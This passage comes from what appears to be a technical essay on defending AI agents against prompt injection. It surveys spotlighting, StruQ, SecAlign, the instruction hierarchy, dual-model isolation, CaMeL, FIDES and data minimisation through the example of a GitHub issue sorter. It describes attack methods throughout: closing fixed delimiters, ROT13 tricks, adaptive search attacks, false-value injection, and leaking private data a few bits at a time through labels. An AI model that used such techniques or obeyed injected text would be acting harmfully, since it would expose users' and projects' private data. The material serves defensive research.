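An allowlist of meanings would reverse the default and refuse everything it doesn't permit, including kinds of text that nobody had foreseen. The issue sorter might filter by topic, accepting only text about a fault in the program, or by intent, accepting only text that reports facts and asks for nothing.

But a program cannot check a topic the way it checks a date. A model has to decide whether a text belongs, so in practice the list is whatever that model accepts. An attacker can search for texts that the model wrongly accepts, just as they can search for texts that a detector misses.

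Even a perfect judge would let some attacks through, because text can be both on topic and dangerous. A stranger can describe a real crash and put an injection among the steps to reproduce it. A topic allowlist would limit the attacker by keeping out requests about invoices or travel bookings. But it might let through a request to find related reports and quote them, which sounds like normal work on a bug yet could expose the private tracker.

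DataFilter is close to an allowlist of topics, since its standing instructions are to keep only content that directly supports the user's task. Wang, Chen and colleagues examined injections that had defeated it and found that some had seemed relevant because they were presented as a necessary step in that task.

The same researchers accidentally built something close to an allowlist of intents when they trained an early version of the filter without showing it the user's request. This version discarded every sentence that resembled an instruction. None of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it, but it also removed harmless instructions that users needed. In the issue sorter, such a filter would delete most of the steps for reproducing a fault. It would probably not stop an adaptive attacker, because a statement about what a company's policy requires can steer a model without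 being phrased as a command.

An allowlist of meanings can be exact only if someone can list all the permitted meanings. The project could make reporters choose the affected component, the version and the symptom from menus, and a program could check every answer. No text written by reporters would then reach the model. But a user whose data the project's software had destroyed could report that only if a maintainer had included data loss in the symptom menu.

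## Marking or encoding text that has to be let in

Maintainers who want to hear about unexpected faults have to include the issue body in the prompt, even though some injections will get past their filters. The program can still mark which part of the prompt a stranger wrote.

### One sentence in six forms

Suppose an issue body consists of the sentence in the first row of this table. The other rows show five ways to present it as data.

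| Method | What the model receives | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | `The "Save" button fails.` | 24 |
| Fixed delimiters | `<<The "Save" button fails.>>` | 28 |
| Random delimiters | `k4Tz9 The "Save" button fails. k4Tz9` | 36 |
| Marker between words | `The^"Save"^button^fails.` | 24 |
| Base64 | `VGhlICJTYXZlIiBidXR0b24gZmFpbHMu` | 32 |
| JSON string | `"The \"Save\" button fails."` | 28 |

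The system prompt also has to explain the mark and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

A stranger who knows a fixed delimiter can type its closing half, so that whatever they write next appears to be outside the marked passage. In an open-source project, anyone can look the delimiter up. A random delimiter prevents this because the program picks a new one for each call, after the stranger has written the issue. Five characters drawn from the 62 unaccented letters and digits give 62⁵ (about 916 million) possibilities.

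Placing a marker between words makes even a fragment from the middle of the passage look different from the developer's instructions. Base64 rewrites every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64, which leaves no readable words. JSON puts the text in quotation marks and escapes each quotation mark inside it by adding a backslash before it.

### Escaping for a parser and for a model

After a string's opening quotation mark, a JSON parser treats everything as part of the value until it reaches a quotation mark that isn't escaped with a backslash. If a stranger types a quotation mark followed by an invented "labels" field, escaping the text keeps it inside the body, and the record's fields stay the same. This works for any text because the parser follows a fixed rule.

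A language model has no such rule, so quotation marks and backslashes affect its output only as far as it learned to use them in training.

Escaping marks where the body ends, and a capable model will usually interpret the marking correctly. But a model can correctly attribute a sentence to a stranger and still act on it. People often want models to act on quoted text, such as when a maintainer pastes an error message that names the package to reinstall.

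### Spotlighting

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested delimiters, word marking and encoding on text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, three OpenAI models that are now obsolete. They generated 1,000 documents, each with an injected command for the model to forget its instructions and answer with a single keyword.

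Without a defence, the injections succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo about 60 per cent of the time. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and adding delimiters halved the success rate. Word marking reduced the rate to 3.1 per cent for summarising the document and 8 per cent for answering questions about it. Encoding reduced these rates to 0 and 1.8 per cent respectively.

The researchers also checked whether the models could still do their work. Word marking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply, because the model made decoding mistakes and sometimes invented content. GPT-4 read encoded text well enough to do most tasks as before. The very low attack success rates for encoding were measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some injections may have failed only because the model could not read them.

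They also defined success strictly, counting an attack as a failure if the model summarised the document as well as mentioning the keyword. This makes sense for measuring whether an injection has taken over the whole answer, but it would miss an attack that made the issue sorter add one sentence from the private tracker to an otherwise good comment.

Hines and colleagues expected attackers to adapt, and they advised against using delimiters at all. Because an attacker can avoid marks between words by writing without spaces, they recommended inserting random marks at random positions. They also warned against ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Applying it twice restores the original, so an attacker can submit text already in ROT13, and the program's encoding will turn it into plain English.

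They preferred Base64 and called it a one-way transformation, although anyone can decode it. Base64 helps because its output contains no spaces and an attacker can spell out very little in it. However, a model that decodes the text to summarise it still has to handle the attacker's words.

### Why the marks have any effect

Hines and colleagues thought marks help by making a text's origin obvious to the model, but admitted they did not clearly understand the effect. Google's experience suggests a less reassuring explanation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, and reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection.

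If that is generally true, the marks work mainly by disrupting the attacker's usual phrases, without necessarily making the model treat the marked text as separate from its instructions. An attacker who finds a phrase that still works when broken up would face little further resistance.

Hines and colleagues compared their method to old telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same wire as speech but at different frequencies. This kept a caller's voice from accidentally operating the exchange, but people who deliberately produced the right tones could still make free calls. Marking may similarly be more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. The friendly email was an accident of this kind, since the assistant took its request for a confirmation as a command to itself.

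Tests with adaptive attackers support this comparison. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting in AgentDojo, where fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. But their search attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, and human competitors found 265 successful injections. "Prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the outside text, did about as badly.

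Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as the use of special delimiter tokens, the version its inventors advised against, so their result is weaker evidence about word marking or Base64. But injections that present the attacker's actions as a routine step in the user's task would probably work against any mark. A model that treats such text as data may still accept it as true information about how to do the task.

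### StruQ's reserved delimiters

In Spotlighting, a few sentences in the prompt tell the model what a mark means. Training can teach the meaning more thoroughly. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gave two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, five reserved tokens to separate the instruction, the data and the response.

StruQ's filter repeatedly removes the reserved strings from the data. It also removes double hash signs, because the researchers found that attackers could use them as a fairly effective imitation marker. Removing them would do some damage in the issue sorter, since GitHub headings start with hash signs and many bug reports have a heading for each part.

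The researchers then trained the models on a mixture of examples:

1. They left half of the examples unchanged.
2. They chose a quarter for a simple attack, which added an instruction from another example to the end of the data.
3. They chose the last quarter for an attack with imitation delimiters, which added a fake answer and then a new instruction.

The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction. Examples without any data stayed unchanged.

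To test StruQ, they put a request to print a fixed phrase at the end of 208 pieces of data. When the attacker copied the real delimiters, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time against the ordinary models and never against StruQ. Attacks on StruQ using delimiters that differed by a typo or a missing space succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, which suggests that the models learned more than particular strings.

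StruQ was much less effective against automatically optimised attacks. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the injection succeeded 9 per cent of the time against Llama and 36 per cent against Mistral. An attack that uses the model's internal calculations to choose its text succeeded 58 and 56 per cent of the time respectively. Nasr and colleagues later trained an attacker that defeated StruQ in every case they tried, mostly by writing text that sounded like a system prompt. The reserved tokens and the filter worked correctly, but the attacker did not need a real delimiter.

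### SecAlign's wrong answers

StruQ trains a model only on right answers. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ᴸ answers of *L* tokens, so making one answer more likely has little effect on the probability of any other particular answer. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong.

In one of their examples, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data asks for a test of whether a number is prime. The data ends with an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to write these answers by hand, because both come from an existing training set. The training reduces the loss

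−log σ( β log [π(*w* | *x*) / π₀(*w* | *x*)] − β log [π(*l* | *x*) / π₀(*l* | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the prompt with its injection, *w* is the preferred answer and *l* is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely.

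SecAlign still depends on delimiters, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) notes that SecAlign, too, removes special tokens from the data. The next table gives the success rate of the strongest optimised attack that Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues tried.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

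These attackers had full access to the model, so the improvement is impressive. But the injection again asked only for a fixed phrase, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer began with that phrase. Meta SecAlign, a later version, was built for more realistic work with tools. In AgentDojo, 2 per cent of fixed attacks succeeded against it, but Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

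### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign divide the prompt into instructions and data. OpenAI's method gives each role a rank, and a model can follow an instruction from a lower-ranked source unless it conflicts with an instruction from a higher-ranked one. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and tool results.

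The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. They made the compatible examples by splitting a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placing these at different ranks, and they rewarded the model for satisfying all of them. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. This is a default-deny rule for instructions, although the model learns it only as a tendency.

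Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63 per cent on the researchers' main tests and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack they had left out of training. The trained model also wrongly refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks would still succeed.

Their method gives developers a reason to separate messages carefully. They advise against templates that put a request and someone else's text in one message, as GitHub's template for summarising a week's issues does. The issue sorter should put its task in the system prompt and deliver the issue as a tool result, which ranks lowest. If the program pasted the issue into the system prompt, the training would help the attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) makes this point about agent software in general. Because models learn to give privileged roles more influence, a wrong label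 gives a stranger's text authority it should not have.

A small set of roles also cannot express every distinction a project makes. A maintainer's comment and a stranger's comment may both arrive as tool results, even though GitHub's integrity filter gives them different levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five ranks, in which violations of the highest ranks count as more serious. More ranks would help only if the program assigned them correctly and attackers could not imitate them. Imitation was still a problem in the October 2026 tests by Edelman and colleagues, where forged user messages inside tool results worked about as well as real ones.

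### How many attempts the attacker had

Companies often publish injection results in a system card, a document about the tests they ran on a new model. A success rate there means little unless the company also says how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from them. The 2026 experiments by Yin and colleagues show how much this matters, and the table compares the best fixed attack with the attacker they trained to write injections.

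| Model | Test | Best fixed attack | Trained attacker, one try | Trained attacker, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 13 datasets | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo | 23% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-5 nano | AgentDojo | 2% | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano, attacker with broader training | AgentDojo | 2% | 52% | 75% |

OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with the instruction hierarchy and also gave GPT-5 defences against injection. "One try" understates the attacker's effort, because the attacker had already practised during its training. The last two rows concern the same model, and the attack became about twice as successful only because the attack's developers added more varied practice tasks. These are small models, and larger ones may resist better, but anyone who used the 2 per cent figure to predict what a determined attacker could do would have been badly misled.

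*r*(*x*) is the probability that a model carries out the request in a marked text *x*. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures the average of *r* over that list, but an attacker looks for the text with the highest *r*. Testing can show only that this maximum is at least as high as the *r* of the best attack found so far. Marking and training often lower the average considerably, but neither sets an upper limit on the maximum. An allowlist that leaves out the branch name limits *r* to zero for that field, because the model never receives the text.

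### What marking costs

Suppose an issue has 3,000 characters and 500 words, and a tokeniser averages four characters per token in English and two in Base64. Suppose also that a single-character mark takes one token and a random five-character mark takes four.

| Form | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | 750 |
| Random delimiters at each end | 758 |
| One-character mark between words | About 1,250 |
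| Random five-character mark between words | About 2,750 |
| Base64 | 2,000 |

Actual token counts depend on the tokeniser, but the order is probably typical. Hines and colleagues recommended random marks throughout the text as a defence against adaptive attackers, and these could use more tokens than Base64. A JSON string usually adds only a few tokens, unless the issue contains many quotation marks or line breaks. Marks in the text still add little to the cost of running an agent compared with some defences that monitor its actions, which Wang, Li and colleagues found could triple that cost.

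Accuracy may matter more than token count. Bug reports often contain code, where spaces and line breaks can change the meaning, so a filter that replaces them all with a marker could hide the reported fault. Base64 preserves the code exactly, but the model has to decode it correctly.

Training adds no marks between words, but it can affect the model's performance. On a general test of answer quality, StruQ left Llama-7B's score almost unchanged and lowered Mistral-7B's from 80.0 to 78.7 per cent, while SecAlign did not lower the score of either model in the table above. Performance on agent tasks seems harder to preserve, since Yin and colleagues left Meta-SecAlign-8B out of their AgentDojo tests because it completed too few ordinary tasks.

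For the issue sorter, random delimiters and the tool-result role add almost no overhead and don't change the reporter's text, so the maintainers might as well use both. These marks don't justify giving the agent access to the private tracker, because a stranger needs to find only one wording that works despite them.

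## Letting only typed answers out of the model that reads the text

Even with random delimiters and the tool-result role, the issue sorter still uses one model both to read a stranger's text and to choose actions. Isolation splits these jobs between two models. A quarantined model reads the free text but has no tools and can return only typed answers, values that a program can check completely, such as one word from a fixed list. An acting model has the tools and receives the answers but never the text. Default-deny now applies to the quarantined model's output. The whole issue body goes in, including any injection, and an allowlist controls what comes out.

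### Eight labels for the issue sorter

Suppose the maintainers replace the label "bug" with "crash", "data loss", "wrong result" and "other bug", keep "feature", "question" and "spam", and add "unclear". A new issue then goes through four steps:

1. Ordinary code sends the title and body to the quarantined model and asks for one of the eight labels.
2. The quarantined model answers.
3. The code compares the answer with the eight permitted words and changes anything else to "unclear".
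4. The acting model receives only the issue's number and label, such as "1347, crash", and decides what to do next.

Constrained decoding can also enforce the list while the model is writing, by preventing it from choosing any token that does not continue a permitted answer. Step 3 is still worth keeping because it takes a line or two of code and catches mistakes in the decoding setup. If the code reports a rejected answer, the error message should not quote the answer, because the acting model might read the message.

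Without "unclear", the quarantined model would have to pick a wrong label when none of the others fitted. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working across many requests. Its quarantined model must similarly return an explicit failure value, if the developer has provided one, when it cannot complete a task from the text it received.

The issue sorter also has to ask reporters for missing details. The quarantined model can answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the report gives the program's version, the operating system and the steps to reproduce the fault. The code then assembles a public comment from sentences the maintainers wrote beforehand, so neither a stranger nor a model writes any part of it.

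### How much a typed answer can carry

An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this limit to bound what a manipulated model can leak in each message.

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight labels | 8 | 3 |
| A label and three yes-or-no answers | 64 | 6 |
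| Whole number from 0 to 999,999 | 1,000,000 | About 20 |
| 280 printable ASCII characters | 95²⁸⁰ | About 1,840 |

The last figure is 280 × log₂ 95. A single printable character needs more than 6 bits, so a stranger cannot send even one letter through a label.

Adding a "summary" field of up to 280 characters to give the acting model more context would undo the isolation. The quarantined model writes the summary and may be following the stranger's instructions, and the type check accepts any text within the limit. *ChannelGuard* (2026) draws the same distinction between typed answers and free text for a gate that passes, compresses or blocks messages between models. The gate's decision carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits, but the text it forwards after compressing a message can carry more. The issue sorter could safely show maintainers a summary on a separate page, as long as the acting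 model never reads it.

Over repeated answers, 614 labels at 3 bits each can carry as much information as 280 characters. The acting model is unlikely to decode a request from a long series of labels, since models seldom decode even invisible text unprompted. A leak is more plausible than a hidden request. If the quarantined model could also read the private tracker, a stranger could open hundreds of issues, each asking the model to encode the next 3 bits of a security report as a public label. Limiting issues per account would slow the leak, but denying the model access to the tracker would prevent it.

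The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how much harm it can do, since one bit is enough to approve a payment. In the issue sorter, a stranger can still get an issue falsely labeled "data loss" and waste a maintainer's evening, though a plausible lie in an ordinary bug report would do the same.

### Opaque variables and the dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a "privileged" model with tools and a quarantined one. The controller between them is ordinary software. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller gets one from the quarantined model and stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, without having seen either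 text.

Such a variable can hold any text because the privileged model handles only its name. As an exception, Willison let the privileged model read answers from a fixed set of categories once code had checked them. The issue sorter uses this exception for its labels.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would waste the whole effort. An attacker can also still use the summary to manipulate the person reading it, for instance by persuading them to paste private text into a website.

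### Six patterns and what each leaves open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six patterns, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
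|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Get a wrong action from the list, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of an email, but not add an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
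| Dual model | The acting model handles outside text only as variables | Falsify what a variable contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's request before the model words its reply | Affect what the program looks up, but not the wording |

Map-reduce matters for the issue sorter because GitHub's template for summarising a week's issues puts them all in one prompt. If the quarantined model read 20 issues together, one injection could change all 20 labels, whereas with a separate call for each issue, an injection can change only the label of the issue that contains it.

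A typed answer is safer when its type is narrower. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. But 30 letters, digits and underscores can carry up to 179 bits and, like a branch name, can spell out a short command. The researchers say only that an injection is unlikely to survive this formatting.

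*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design, in which the quarantined agent may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. One test case is an agent that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. Its quarantined agent reads the report and returns a bug category, the expected size of the fix and a list of suspicious passages in the code. It identifies each passage by file number, start line and end line, and ordinary code converts the file number into a file name.

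A planner that has never seen the report then writes three plans for the fix. A second model, which has read the report, compares them and returns only the number of the best one. In this and two other test cases, attacks that had worked on ordinary agents all failed.

The researchers also limit the length of lists, because many small values together could encode a message. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, the three numbers for one passage carry about 30 bits, so a list of around 60 passages could carry as much information as the 280-character summary.

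An attacker who controls the quarantined agent can still do harm through false answers. A stranger could make it identify the lines that check passwords as the source of a bug, and the acting agent might then "fix" working security code. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their definition of an attack, and their claim that such an attacker can do no harm to the agent overall is too strong. False answers do less damage when a program can combine many of them. The shopping agent built by Jacob and colleagues takes the median of review scores, so one dishonest review hardly matters, but an issue usually has only one reporter.

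### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

An attacker can still choose the value of a correctly typed answer. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reports that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this flaw in his own pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. That address is also a valid email address, so it passes the type check and the document goes to the attacker.

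The researchers' system, CaMeL, prevents this by recording where each value came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, before it sees any outside data.
2. An interpreter (software that runs a program step by step) executes it and calls the quarantined model when the program needs something from a text.
3. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording its source and who may read it. A value derived from another value inherits its tags.
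4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

In Willison's example, a program fetches an email, extracts Bob's address and sends him a reminder. The email is untrusted, so the address extracted from it is too. The policy allows any program to fetch an email, but to send one only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user first.

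The issue sorter could have a policy that text derived from the private tracker never goes into a public comment. The interpreter would enforce this no matter how persuasive the stranger's issue was, because it checks the tags and does not interpret the text.

CaMeL has much less effect on false data that its policies allow. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false values instead of commands. These attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0 per cent against CaMeL's two-model design without policies, and 23.1 per cent with policies. Some of them made the quarantined model extract the wrong value by imitating the delimiters around the data.

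### How FIDES labels a conversation

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. FIDES therefore labels the planner's whole conversation as well as the individual values.

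Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks up to two policies before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted, though a developer can exempt a value such as the text of a message. The second lets the agent send information only if every recipient may read it. GitHub's integrity filter compares similar labels, but does so before an agent reads an item.

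When part of a tool's result is less trusted than the conversation, FIDES puts that part into a variable and leaves the rest visible. The planner can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the first policy blocks further actions with consequences. The planner can instead ask a quarantined model a question.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any of them does and reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. The yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but its label also records its type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted prose.

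FIDES does not stop people from inferring private information from what the agent does. Suppose a stranger files an issue guessing at a security hole, and the issue sorter publicly marks it as a duplicate of something in the private tracker. The stranger would learn that the hole is real, even though the agent quoted nothing from the tracker and leaked only a single bit.

### Results on AgentDojo

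Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack that names the agent's tools. The basic planner in the next table reads every tool result directly. The last four columns give the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack in each of AgentDojo's four simulated settings.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
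|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks alone stopped every injection, even with the basic planner. The variables and the quarantined model mainly made the agent more useful under those checks, except on travel tasks. The injection counts exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that altered a text without changing what the agent did. The version they tested did not use constrained decoding, because few AgentDojo tasks need it.

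Two later studies report a larger loss for CaMeL. *AgentSys* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, which completed 63.5 per cent of ordinary tasks without a defence and 30.0 per cent with CaMeL. Attack success fell from 30.7 per cent to zero. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers present rival systems, so the researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss reported in the original CaMeL and FIDES papers at up to 30 per cent.

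Better planners recover part of the loss. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent with the policies still enforced.

*AutoDojo* (2026) found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time even against an undefended newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The zero attack success rates for CaMeL and FIDES are still more valuable than a low rate from a detector, because the policy check does not depend on the attack's wording, and an attacker who tries 800 wordings still cannot turn an untrusted label into a trusted one.

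But the labels and policies have to be correct. *A2M* (2026) attacked an agent with a defence modelled on FIDES, and 11.1 to 22.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on their goal. The paper distinguishes this setup from the original FIDES, so the result shows only that using the same general design does not guarantee the same results.

### Plans that depend on the text

Isolation works best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo tasks as data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the agent reads. About 5 per cent of the office tasks, 10 per cent of the travel tasks and over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks were data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of these by design.

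These are also the tasks on which an ordinary agent is most vulnerable. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, an adaptive attack succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user had left the choice of action open, and 13.9 per cent when the user had fully specified the task. An agent that is meant to take instructions from a document has no general way to tell a legitimate instruction from an injected one. The low completion rates are therefore partly due to the fact that nobody can yet automate these tasks safely.

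A planner can prepare for some variation by writing branches into its program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, and its planner writes the whole program in advance, with loops and alternatives for what the screen might show. This is much harder for a long investigation, such as the maintainer's attempt to find out why the project's tests keep failing. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that such designs suit software engineering less well because an agent has to keep inspecting results and revising its strategy.

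### Policies, approvals and delays

Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy can contain the same mistakes as any other list. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a gate checked a tool's arguments only if their names were on a list that included "recipient", "to" and "email". AgentDojo's email tool used the names "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate missed them. A default-deny policy would have required every argument to be trusted unless the developer had exempted it by name, so it would have blocked the email.

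When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Willison worries that people who are asked too often will approve everything. Kolluri and colleagues reply that tests usually ignore how many approvals an agent without these defences would need to be equally safe. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies and can plan around them. Without any human help, it completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It also reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

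PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a text instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But, like a maintainer's thumbs-up on an issue, the endorsement would also cover any hidden instruction that the person missed. Approving each action is more tedious, but it shows the person what the agent is about to do.

The extra model calls take time as well. FIDES asks its quarantined model one question at a time and makes one tool call at a time, though Costa and colleagues say that developers could combine some of these. Wang, Li and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some kept agents safe mostly by refusing complex tasks early.

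The issue sorter avoids most of these drawbacks because its plan hardly varies. To label issues and request missing details, it needs only the quarantined model and ordinary code that can apply the label and post the prepared sentences. The maintainers need an acting model only for work that requires judgement, such as following up a crash report, and a label alone may give that model too little information.

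## Keeping private data out of the prompt and out of attackers' hands

The version of the issue sorter that only labels issues and requests details cannot reveal an unfixed security hole, because no part of it reads the private tracker. Many other programs need private data. An online shop that uses a model to answer customers has to give the model some information about their orders, and an assistant that books appointments needs its user's details. The developer of such a program can limit what goes into the prompt and where information can go after a model has read it.

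### Redaction and minimisation

Redaction is a form of denylist filtering that removes recognised secrets and identifiers, such as passwords and card numbers, and leaves everything else in place, whereas minimisation uses an allowlist to supply only the fields a task needs.

Suppose a shop uses an outside company's model to draft replies to customers whose parcels are late. One developer sends the whole customer record after redacting email addresses, 16-digit card numbers and common personal names. Another sends only the tracking number, the delivery status and the customer's message.

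| Field | Value | With redaction | With minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Lopes | Removed | Not sent |
| Email | Her address | Removed | Not sent |
| Card number | 16 digits | Removed | Not sent |
| Member number | M-20417-K | Sent | Not sent |
| Delivery note | "Ring twice, I use a wheelchair" | Sent | Not sent |
| Tracking number | 16 digits | Removed by mistake | Sent |
| Status | Delayed | Sent | Sent |
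| Message | A question about the parcel, with her member number and email address | Sent without the email address | Sent in full |

The redactor has no rule for recognising member numbers, so the outside company receives the customer's number. Minimisation withholds the number without having to recognise it. The delivery note contains no identifier, but combined with the member number it reveals a particular customer's disability to the outside company.

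Neither method removes all the private data from the message, which is free text that the task needs. Minimisation alone does worse here, because it sends the email address as well as the member number. The shop should choose the fields first, then redact only the message, which also keeps the tracking number intact.

The record can make this redaction more accurate. The program already has Maria's member number and the other withheld values, so it can search her message for them, ignoring differences in case, spaces and hyphens. This denylist covers all her recorded details, but not a neighbour's name or a medical condition she mentions.

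The reply should greet Maria by name, but her name doesn't need to be in the prompt. The model can write a placeholder, and ordinary code can replace it with her name afterwards, much as Willison's controller displays a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives.

### AirGapAgent

The shop can write its allowlist once, because every late parcel calls for the same fields. A personal assistant needs a different list for each task, since a doctor's office may need to know about a patient's medication and a restaurant does not. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, therefore had a language model choose the fields:

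1. The user states the task.
2. A model called the minimiser reads the task and the user's profile, and selects the fields that the task needs.
3. A second model talks to the outsider, such as a restaurant, and has access only to those fields.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the second model can refer the request to the user.

If *t* is the task, *P* the profile, *M* the minimiser, *q* the outsider's question and *C* the second model, then

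*P*′ = *M*(*t*, *P*) and answer = *C*(*q*, *t*, *P*′)

The question *q* never reaches *M*, so the outsider cannot influence the choice of fields. In the worst case, *C* reveals all of *P*′, but nothing else from *P*.

The researchers tested this against an attack they call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents circumstances that would justify sharing the information. In one example, during a restaurant booking, the outsider claims that aliens will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. They compared AirGapAgent with an ordinary agent that had the whole profile in its prompt, using invented people and tasks such as booking a table, and asked multiple-choice questions about one field at a time. The first three columns of figures give the share of private information each agent withheld, and the last two give the share of necessary information it supplied when there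 was no attack.

| Model | Withheld: ordinary agent, no attack | Withheld: ordinary agent, attacked | Withheld: AirGapAgent, attacked | Supplied: ordinary agent | Supplied: AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
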